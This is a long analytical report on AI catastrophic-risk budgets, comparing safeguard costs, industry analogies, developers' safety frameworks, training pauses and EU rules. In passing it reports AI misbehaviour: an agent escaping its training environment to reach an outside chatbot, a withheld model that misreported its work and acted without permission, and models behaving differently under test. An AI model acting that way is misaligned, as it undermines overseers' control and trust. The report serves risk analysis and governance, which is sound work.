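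The price of monitoring also depends on where the compute comes from. Anthropic says customers want more compute than it has. If it took away 4% of the compute that serves them and lost 4% of its revenue, the cost would be about $1.3 billion a year, or $43 million per unit. The same amount of compute is about 1.6% of what the company spent on training, research and internal use, so it could instead take the compute from there and accept slightly slower progress.

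In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a similar choice for a lab whose AI is taking over AI research. Gan measures the resulting loss of services to customers. Taking compute from customers reduces their services immediately. Taking it from research on more capable models gives safety research more time, but customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that the research would eventually free up.

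Under Gan's central assumptions, taking compute for safety from customers is cheaper than taking it from research if customers would receive more than 63.5% of all compute once the research is complete. If research already uses more than about 64% of compute, however, slowing the research is cheaper in any case. Gan cites one lab's accounts for 2026, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to things other than serving paying customers. This favours taking the compute from research, although the model is illustrative and its risk figures come from a scenario rather than data.

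Published figures do not show how much developers now spend to reduce risk by a given amount. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development went to safety in a sample week in July. The company's draft prospectus gave no figure for spending on safety research and described the returns on that research as unclear. It also said that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. The 25 engineers may therefore have to leave other safety work, and the comparison should include any risk this adds elsewhere.

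### Paying with time

Developers also reduce risk by delaying training. Anthropic delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests, even though rivals could use the time to win customers, investors and researchers.

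How much risk a delay removes depends on how quickly safety research progresses, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows why this uncertainty makes it hard to promise both a risk limit and a completion date. In one scenario, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows without new safety knowledge. A lab that put all its compute into safety research could halve the danger about every 2.9 months, so it would need about 17 months to meet the limit. The lab has 30 months before a rival might overtake it, and it also needs compute to develop the model.

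If safety research turned out to be half as productive, the safety work alone would take about 34 months, and the lab would have to break its promise on either the risk limit or the date. A developer should decide in advance which one it would change, and under a risk budget it changes the date.

### What a tenfold error does

With the extra monitoring, the model uses 52.5 units. If that estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true figure could be from about 5 to 525 units. The developer did not need the monitoring if the figure is 5, but if it is 525, this one model uses more than two and a half times the company-wide limit.

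The mean of the range should count against the allotment, for the reasons given earlier. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, 90% confidence that the true value is within a factor of ten of 52.5 units implies a mean of about 140 units, twice the allotment. Adding the engineers' work would lower the best guess to 32.5 units if the two reductions simply add up, but the mean would still be about 87 units, which is above the allotment.

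The developer could also pay for better evidence. If further tests left the best guess at 52.5 but narrowed the range to a factor of about 3.5, the mean would fall to 70 units and the model would just fit. If the tests instead showed that the risk is higher than expected, the developer would at least avoid a release that breaks its limit.

Large errors matter less when the developer is comparing safeguards. If the starting risk is really ten times higher, the monitoring and the engineers should each remove about ten times as many units, and the engineers are still about 20 times cheaper per unit. The developer would choose wrongly only if it had overestimated the engineers' effect relative to monitoring by a factor of more than 20. A budget with uncertain numbers is therefore more reliable for choosing safeguards than for proving that the company is within its limit.

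### Error budgets in software

Software companies already use error budgets to decide when to stop releasing new features. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes how this works for an online game at Google. The team sets a reliability target, such as answering 99.9% of requests correctly, and the remaining 0.1% is the error budget. If the game receives a million requests in four weeks, 1,000 of them can fail.

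As long as the game meets its target, the team can release changes as usual. If the game has used more than its budget over the previous four weeks, the team stops all changes except urgent repairs and security fixes until the game meets its target again. Changes cause about 70% of the service's outages, so a freeze addresses the main source of errors.

The policy also requires action before the budget runs out. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, the team must investigate it and give at least one fix the highest priority. The chief technology officer settles disagreements about the calculation.

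Google Cloud (2018) describes a freeze as a drastic last resort and suggests first moving staff time from new features to reliability. In its three-threshold version, automatic alerts warn the reliability engineers, who ask the developers for help if they need it. The engineers block releases if the 30-day budget runs out before anyone has found the cause.

An AI developer could copy the rule about single incidents. Under the hypothetical odds used earlier, one breach like the one at Hugging Face would use up the year's entire 200 units, so it should trigger an investigation and probably a freeze.

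The comparison is weaker on measurement. Google's engineers can count 1,000 failed requests and see when they have used up their budget. An AI developer deducts estimates of the risk of an event that has probably never happened, so it could exceed its limit for years without noticing. A service that has used up its error budget can also recover within weeks.

### Aircraft, reactors and banks

The aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour is itself the result of a budget. European guidance on aircraft systems, known as AMC 25.1309, explains the calculation. Large aircraft used to have about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which allowed a total of 1 in 10 million per flight-hour for system failures. They then assumed that an aircraft has about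 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic and gave each an equal share:

1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

Engineers divide each share further among the parts involved. If a catastrophe requires two independent computers to fail in the same hour, each computer can fail about once in 32,000 hours, because multiplying the two chances gives one in a billion. The regulators admitted that the number 100 was arbitrary, so an AI developer doesn't need a perfect theory before it divides up its limit. But aircraft engineers can test how often a computer fails, and they could derive the total from an accident record.

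US nuclear regulators use a similar method for individual decisions. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, a change to a plant counts as very small if it raises the yearly chance of core damage by less than 1 in a million, which is the size of the invented developer's unit. An increase of up to 1 in 100,000 may be acceptable if the plant's total stays below 1 in 10,000. Regulators would normally reject a larger increase. Operators also have to track the cumulative effect of their changes, so they gain little by splitting a large increase into small ones.

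Banks budget for losses rather than accidents. Many measure a trading desk's risk by its value at risk, the loss it should exceed on only one day in 100, for example. The bank sets a limit for each desk, and traders who would exceed it have to sell positions or get permission. The desks' figures do not simply add up. If two desks each have a value at risk of $10 million and their results are independent and follow a bell curve, the total is

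√(10² + 10²) ≈ $14 million

because the desks rarely have their worst days together. If both have made the same bet, the total is $20 million. In the financial crisis of 2008, many investments that had seemed unrelated lost value at the same time, and banks lost far more than their models had suggested.

Banking supervisors can check these estimates relatively quickly. If a bank's estimate of its one-in-100 daily loss is accurate, its losses should exceed that amount on two or three of the 250 trading days in a year. Under the international rules introduced in the 1990s, a bank with five or more such days might have to hold more capital, and ten or more cast serious doubt on its model. An AI developer can't check its estimate of the probability of a catastrophe this way, but it could check its estimates for smaller events in its risk model, such as agents leaving their test environment.

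### A monthly cap on existential risk

The closest published proposal for frontier AI, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, suggests that the government limit the existential risk each company creates to a level such as 1% a month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk over a future period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. A company could choose how to stay within the cap, perhaps by using a less efficient but safer kind of model.

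The 1% figure comes from a worked example in which the AI Futures Project supposes that AI development at full speed would carry a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover. It also supposes that the cap could reduce this risk to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Spread across three companies, the 40% risk averages roughly 1% per company per month. In the invented developer's units, that is 10,000 a month, about 600 times that developer's limit, and for a much worse harm. The project calls the threshold "enormously high" but defends it as an improvement on what would otherwise happen. The threshold therefore reflects what the project thinks is achievable, which may be far from acceptable.

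### Using up the allowance

A budget may encourage a developer to take risks it would otherwise have avoided. After paying for the extra monitoring, the invented developer has 17.5 units left for released models, and some team will want to use them. Under ALARP, the duty to keep reducing a risk until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit, the developer should ask whether it can avoid using any of them at little cost.

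However, ALARP does not always require more than the budget does. By the earlier calculation with HSE's figures, removing one unit is worth at most £600 a year if a typical event kills 60 people. If a pound is taken as equal to a dollar, the engineers would be worth their price only if a typical event killed about 30,000 people, and the monitoring only if it killed about 600,000. For smaller events, the developer buys these safeguards only to stay within its limit.

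For the largest events, ALARP can require far more. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity seems infinite. In that case, hardly any cost would be grossly disproportionate. The developer can combine the two approaches by treating each allotment as a maximum, cancelling unused units at the end of the year, and requiring every team that asks for units to list the safeguards it rejected and their price per unit.

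### Safeguards that fail together

Another objection is that risks with common causes can't simply be added. The sum of the activities' risks is still a useful upper limit, as it is for several developers, if each estimate includes those causes. Multiplying the failure rates of safeguards that have common causes of failure can be much more misleading.

Suppose the developer gets its figure of 99.5% from two filters, one that stops 90% of the attacks that AI adds and one that stops 95%. If the filters fail independently, 10% × 5% = 0.5% of those attacks get past both, which leaves 82.5 units of risk. But if every attack that gets past the stronger filter also gets past the weaker one, the two together stop only 95%, which leaves 825 units, ten times as much.

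*CENTRY* acknowledges that data, hardware and models are not independent sources of risk, and includes any interactions between them in the three shares. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but a developer could overlook a weakness that affects several activities. For example, if the same monitoring system protects released models and internal agents, a fault in it would raise the risk from both. The developer should estimate the chance of such a fault once and include its effect in both allotments.

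### Estimates by people who need more room

A team that is over its allotment can buy safeguards or change its assumptions. In the misuse example, raising the safeguards' estimated success rate from 99.5% to 99.6% reduces the charge from 82.5 to 66 units. That revision would save the developer the cost of the engineers, and hardly anyone could prove it wrong. SaferAI expects competition between developers to push their risk estimates down.

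JPMorgan Chase had this problem with a risk limit in January 2012. Its Chief Investment Office was over its value-at-risk limit, and the bank adopted a new model that roughly halved the estimate, which brought the office back within the limit. The office's trades went on to lose about $6 billion. A US Senate investigation later criticised the switch to the new model, which also contained errors.

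Developers can also lower their figures by leaving things out. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that if rules for counting the compute used to build a model exclude discarded versions or repeated calculations, developers can hide substantial parts of their work from oversight. A risk budget could similarly leave out the risk from testing unreleased models or from contractors using a model without filters, although both have already caused problems.

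One remedy is to have someone outside the company make the estimates. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes that an outside organisation or government agency run AI forecasting systems with read-only access to every frontier lab's code, training runs and research notes. Each system would independently estimate the chance of specific events within one to 12 months, such as a biological disaster after a model's release. This would make it harder for a company to choose convenient assumptions. But the forecasting systems would be built on frontier models, so they might share weaknesses with the models they assess.

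Outside assessors may also come under pressure. The AI Futures Project expects companies to try to persuade assessors that their AI is safe, and warns that a government could use the assessors' subjective judgements to punish a company it dislikes. A developer can at least make a change of method visible by calculating each charge with both the old and new methods for a year and using the higher result.

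SaferAI argues that publishing estimates improves them over time, even if they are poor at first. It says that in nuclear power, the effort to produce numbers led experts to disclose their methods and invite criticism, which eventually improved both the estimates and the safety of reactors. An internal budget that outsiders cannot read would bring fewer of these benefits.

### Risk from other companies

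A company can stay within its risk budget while the industry's total risk keeps rising. Ziosi and colleagues list how to measure this accumulation as an open problem. The company may also have little influence on the total, since its rivals can continue at full speed.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that compete for commercial leadership. Each gains from being faster but counts only its own share of the danger it adds. In the central scenario, the labs complete the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, while under a common rule they would take 69 months. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partway, so total risk falls much less than under a common rule. These numbers depend on assumptions taken partly from the AI Futures Project's example, including the 75% risk at full speed.

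This is a good argument for a common limit, and industry leaders have made similar ones. According to the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), their proposals for a slowdown depend on cooperation between companies and, to some extent, on government regulation. But a company can use its own risk budget to find cheap safeguards, and to impose a common limit, a regulator will need companies that know how to estimate and divide their risk.

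Until regulators can trust such estimates, they could set rules for compute, which is easier to check. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Disguising other research as safety work would be pointless because competitors would get the published results too.

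The requirement for customers matters because, in Gan's model of competing labs, making every lab spend 25% of its compute on safety reduces the risk of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%. The risk falls to 4% if the labs also agree on a slower pace. The AI Futures Project would still prefer a cap on risk in the long run, because fixed shares of compute slow development mainly at the earlier, less dangerous stages.

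## How developers decide that a risk is acceptable

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all publish policies on catastrophic risk, but none requires the estimated risk to be below a limit, such as 1 in 5,000 a year, before a release. Instead, someone at the company judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, the argument for safety is strong enough, or the model has passed a test. The table shows the rules in force at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 and the rules the other three published in 2025.

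| Developer | What the company has to conclude | Main evidence | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | There is a strong argument that the model is safe enough | Risk reports every three to six months | Executives, the board and a trust, for large advances in capability |
| OpenAI | Safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm | Reports on capabilities and on safeguards | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
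| Google DeepMind | The risk is at an acceptable level | A safety case for each dangerous capability the model has reached | A corporate governance body |
| Meta | The model would not significantly help anyone carry out a catastrophic scenario | Threat scenarios, and tests of the abilities they require | Senior managers |
| xAI | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | Benchmarks | Unclear |

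OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability. The company doesn't release a model that reaches the High level until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks. At the Critical level, it also needs such safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The evidence includes one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

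The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far above the threshold in California law. It also doesn't specify how unlikely severe harm has to be for the risk to be acceptable, so two careful people could apply it to the same evidence and reach opposite decisions.

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers' policies commonly include a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability arrives before the safeguards for it. But in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like a pause. They also found it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto.

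### xAI's limit on dangerous answers

xAI appears to be the only one of the five with a numerical pass mark for releasing a model. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. For loss of control, it requires a model to lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie.

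A number like this has an advantage over a word like "sufficient" because a model can clearly fail the test, and an outsider with the same questions can check the result. But an answer rate is what Campos and colleagues call a key control indicator, a measure of how well a safeguard works. It doesn't measure how many people ask, how much the answers help them, or how many deaths could follow.

Suppose 1,000 people a year want a model's help to kill more than 50 people, each asks one question, and the model answers 5% of them. The invented developer would stay within its limit of 1 in 5,000 only if an answer raised each of those 50 people's chance of success by no more than 1 in 250,000. If 100,000 people asked, the model would help 5,000 of them, and the highest acceptable increase would fall to 1 in 25 million, even though the answer rate would still be 5%. The rate also counts every question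 equally, so a model that reveals a few textbook facts can get the same score as one that reveals the hardest step in making a weapon.

A threshold also protects people only if the company keeps it. An earlier draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version left them out. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, released a month before the final version, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The draft was not binding, and xAI may have had good reasons for the change, but outsiders can't tell whether it removed the thresholds because they were poorly set or because they were inconvenient.

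### How twelve frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed the frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit, using 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% for a structured commitment with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas. One researcher scored governance, another scored the other three areas, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

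| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion | 51% | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% |

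The last row shows what a company could score by copying the best existing commitment on each criterion. That company would score 54% for treating risks, which covers safeguards, and 51% overall, almost three times the median. The biggest gains would be in governance, where good practices exist but few companies adopt them. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk is 0%, and seven companies score 0% for involving internal auditors.

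Copying one another would help companies much less with risk limits, which belong to the area where the best combined score is 28%. All twelve companies score below 25% on defining the risk they will tolerate. Many use words such as "severe" without giving a measurable condition, and none publishes probability or severity scores for the risks it has identified. A company that wants a numerical limit would have to take one from another industry or develop its own.

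These scores describe documents, and a company may be more or less careful in private than its policy suggests. A company also earns credit for committing to hire outside auditors, even if the auditors turn out to be weak. Rankings can also depend on wording. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind because its commitments are more explicit, while two other indices that also consider research and published test results rank Google DeepMind higher.

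SaferAI also had a stake in the results. Its researchers derived the criteria from a framework that SaferAI staff had proposed, and it helped write the policy of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%. SaferAI published its reasons for every score, which partly addresses this concern. The low scores on risk limits are also consistent with the policies themselves, which contain few numbers.

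### Anthropic's new policy

Anthropic's 34% is for the May 2025 version of its policy. In February 2026 the company replaced it with version 3.0, which thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* examines. Earlier versions matched sets of safeguards to levels of capability and promised that Anthropic would not go ahead without them. Under the new version, the promise not to release potentially unsafe models applies only when Anthropic is ahead of its competitors. The company argues that the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards.

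In place of the old levels, Anthropic promises to make a strong argument for safety and to publish a risk report every three to six months. Because it releases models more often than that, it explains with each new model what has changed since the last report. When it realises that an internal model requires the same explanation, it has 30 days to provide one. The reports are supposed to describe a model's total risk even when the model adds little to the danger from competitors. This addresses one of the main weaknesses of judging models by marginal risk.

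The policy also gives senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust a veto over large advances in capability. The trust's veto is valuable because the trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, has no financial stake in the company and so doesn't gain from a launch. But thezvi finds no test that a model has to pass before an ordinary release, so the veto may never apply to a series of smaller steps that add up to a large advance.

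thezvi's main objection is that Anthropic both makes the argument and decides whether it is strong enough. A company that badly wants to release a model can always convince itself. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the policy at Anthropic, thinks that it still achieves the original aims of pushing the company to reduce risks, testing safety practices and building agreement about the dangers. The reports do give outsiders far more to criticise than a list of levels did. However, the policy doesn't appear to say which rating would be too high. When Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August, readers had no rule for telling whether "low" was still acceptable.

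The policy's old threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The new one omits radiological and nuclear weapons and treats known chemical and biological weapons separately from novel ones. For known weapons, Anthropic keeps its existing protections on essentially all new models and aims to argue that small teams are not "significantly" more likely to cause a catastrophe. The policy also no longer has a separate category for cyberattacks, although the most serious incidents of 2026 involved AI agents breaking into other organisations' computers.

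### OpenAI's staged reviews

On 18 November OpenAI described how it controls a model through three stages, which are research, use by staff and public release. A safety review of both the model and its safeguards comes before each move to the next stage, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

When OpenAI relies mainly on isolation during research, it tests the isolation by having groups of its strongest models try to break out. A central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers' own programs have no off switch.

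OpenAI considers it a major change in risk when its staff start using a model, since the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before staff use begins, the company tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing, and replays records of past coding work to see how the new model would behave. Before public release, it runs further tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and looks again at the alerts from staff use.

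Training runs have their own approval process. In guidelines published in September, OpenAI lists the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as approvers, and asks for dissenting views before a run starts. thezvi would add the board and ordinary technical staff, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management.

These reviews happen early enough to prevent the kind of harm the Hugging Face breach caused, which a review before public release would miss. The result a model needs in order to pass is less clear. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives no pass mark for any of the three kinds of evidence it describes: fixed tests, observations from training and real use, and AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave.

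The post does give some evidence that the tests are informative. In one study, models that often reasoned about how a test worked ignored warnings more often in the test than in real use, whereas a model that was trying to look good would be expected to ignore them less often in the test. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use. The test was therefore useful for comparing models, but it was a poor measure of how often they would misbehave, and a risk estimate depends on that rate.

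Outside assessors can now examine some of this evidence. In November OpenAI reached agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that evaluators would have access like that of employees. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more employees and expects to deepen the arrangement over time. It has not announced any right for assessors to veto a release.

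### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI says that it will slow or stop when continuing would pose an "unacceptable safety risk". On 18 August 2026 it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and that its largest planned training run was on hold. It had also warned that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Its framework already required safeguards during the development of models at that level, so the company had set part of its criterion for slowing or stopping in advance.

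The framework doesn't specify how good those safeguards must be before training can restart. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI kept frontier training on pause to establish alignment benchmarks, which suggests it worked out some of the conditions during the pause. The article also reports that the changes would increase computing overhead by 20% during development.

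The second pause followed a breach of containment on 20 September, when an agent in a training exercise used a gap in OpenAI's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the exercise ran for about another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while it investigated and blocked the route in two independent layers of its systems.

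OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a rule beforehand that such an escape would halt all this work, or a standard for restarting it. It has since set its systems to stop a task automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. That criterion is clear but applies only to the one task, and deciding whether to pause everything else still requires judgement.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says that by pausing it lost ground to competitors without knowing whether they follow comparable standards. This loss makes the pause fairly strong evidence that the company took the incident seriously. The pause is much weaker evidence of the level of risk at which OpenAI would stop next time.

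### Models that stayed unreleased

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on alignment tests. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the new model was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

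OpenAI's criterion was apparently that a new model should not be clearly worse than the last one. OpenAI could compare the two models, so the tests may well have existed beforehand, but it has not published how large a decline it would accept. Altman called the cancellation part of the normal course of business and said the model would not have been good for users, so it is hard to tell how much of the decision was about catastrophic risk and how much was about product quality.

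Comparing a model with its predecessor is a weak test for catastrophic risk, even if a company applies it strictly. If a new model exceeds its authority as often as the old one but is ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe when it does, it would pass with ten times the risk. The first model in the series also sets the standard for all later ones, whether or not anyone worked out how dangerous it was.

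OpenAI hopes to reuse the cancelled model's base for further training. It has since published system cards for GPT-6.2, which include tests of whether it misleads users or gets around restrictions.

Anthropic's reasons for keeping Model 2 internal are less clear. The company finished training it in July 2026, and two more internal models, Model 3 and Model 4, followed by October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic rated the risk from its July models, including Model 2, as low, so the rating alone doesn't explain the decision. The model might have failed a safety test, cost too much to run, or been finished too soon before a better one. Anthropic hasn't stated a reason, so nobody outside the company can tell what criterion it applied or when it chose it.

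The Indian Express reports that these unreleased models sped up Anthropic's own research, so the risk from using them internally remained. Anthropic separately delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, but InfoCom reports that Anthropic said this decision was unrelated to any safety incidents.

### Did Anthropic cross its own threshold?

Anthropic set one relevant criterion in advance, an early warning threshold that is crossed if AI makes the company's progress twice as fast as it would be without AI. In its review of the August risk report, METR questioned Anthropic's conclusion that the July models had not crossed this threshold.

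Alongside that review, METR published a much more detailed study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks analysing internal data and interviewing about 15 staff. As thezvi reports, it concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The clearest evidence is a combined benchmark score, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8).

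METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, mainly to researchers using AI as an assistant rather than to AI working alone. It saw no major bottleneck to further progress in the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and Anthropic's policy as showing that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". But a doubling compared with last year differs from a doubling compared with what the researchers would achieve without AI. The table shows how much AI speeds up progress if it accounts for different shares of the increase, assuming it gave no help before October 2025.

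| Share of the increase due to AI | Progress 1.5 times as fast as before | 1.9 times | 2.8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

At METR's central figure of 1.9, Anthropic would still be just below its threshold even if AI accounted for the whole increase. But AI was already helping researchers before October 2025. If it had made them 10% faster by then, the 1.9 in the bottom row would become about 2.1, which is above the threshold. METR's other evidence included interviews and surveys that were consistent with AI doubling the pace. The available figures therefore make it plausible that Anthropic has crossed its threshold, but they don't support a firm yes or no.

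Anthropic chose the threshold in advance but apparently did not settle how to measure whether it had been crossed. Its published estimates rose from at least 1.5 to about 1.7 in the weeks before METR's report, while staff using its most capable internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Either staff greatly overestimate the effect, or most of their extra output does little to speed up the work as a whole. A threshold needs a fixed measure as well as a fixed number; otherwise the company can argue about which measure to use after it sees the results.

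Readers can't settle the dispute because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepts that the redactions make the study harder to check. In a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details are commercially sensitive and could help others speed up, which would increase the risk. This is a reasonable argument for withholding research methods, but not for withholding the company's own conclusion about its threshold. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's findings and promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stands relative to its policy.

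### A proposal for shared thresholds

By 1 December OpenAI had proposed industry-wide capability thresholds. Under the plan, as InfoCom describes it, companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed level of capability. The requirements for passing the first level would focus on whether people can monitor the models, a task OpenAI says becomes harder as models become more capable. The company leaves open who would enforce the levels.

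OpenAI would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a 1 in 8 chance has a perplexity of about 8, and a lower score means better prediction. The levels would give companies a criterion before they make a decision, but "adequate" safeguards would still need a definition, and perplexity is at best a rough guide to danger. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

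## What regulators require and what they can refuse

Existing law on frontier AI requires developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but none of the regimes in the table sets a probability of catastrophe that a model must stay below, a gap they share with OpenAI's proposal.

| Regime | Who sets the limit | Who estimates the risk | Who checks | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
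| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer | The developer | Outside evaluators and the EU's AI Office | The developer or the European Commission |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | The developer | The developer | State officials and, under some rules, outside auditors | The developer |
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | No published limit | No published estimate | Unclear | The federal government |
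| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Congress, for the size of the harm but not its probability | The developer and outside evaluators | The Commerce Department | The developer or a federal judge |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | An outside auditor and a board committee | The developer |

### How the EU's Code of Practice works

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it treats as posing "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code. The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety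 and security. Meta isn't listed, so it would have to show compliance another way.

The safety chapter contains the procedure for accepting a risk. As Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, describe it, a developer has to:

1. write down the criteria it will use to decide whether a risk is acceptable;
2. identify the model's risks, which must include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation;
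3. estimate the probability and severity of each risk;
4. compare the results with its criteria, allowing a safety margin;
5. proceed only if each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

The criteria are mostly risk tiers, which are levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards. Each tier must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The developer must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. It may include a risk estimate in the definition of a tier, but it does not have to. The invented developer, for example, could include its limit of 1 in 5,000 a year.

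The Code allows developers to express the risk estimate in words, either as a score such as "moderate" or "critical" or as a combination such as an unlikely event with a high impact. They may instead give a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros. This freedom weakens the requirement to judge the overall risk, because ratings in words cannot be added together.

The safety margin has to allow for three kinds of error: the model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may have missed something, and people may get around the safeguards. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't give a size, so a developer could defend either a tenfold or a hundredfold margin as appropriate. In the earlier example, a model that would add 0.002 cyberattacks a year without safeguards just meets the limit if the safeguards stop 90% of them. The safeguards would have to stop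 99% with a tenfold margin and 99.9% with a hundredfold margin.

The timing of the criteria is another weakness, because a developer may have seen some test results before it has to confirm its framework. It must do so within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on sale. It can revise the framework later, but must record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five working days.

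If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. The rule applies to developing and using a model as well as selling it, so it covers tests before release.

### What the AI Office sees

By the day of the launch, the developer gives the AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable, who decided to proceed and how. The report may be up to 15 working days late if the Office has received a shorter version and thinks the developer is acting in good faith. The Office therefore doesn't license models before release.

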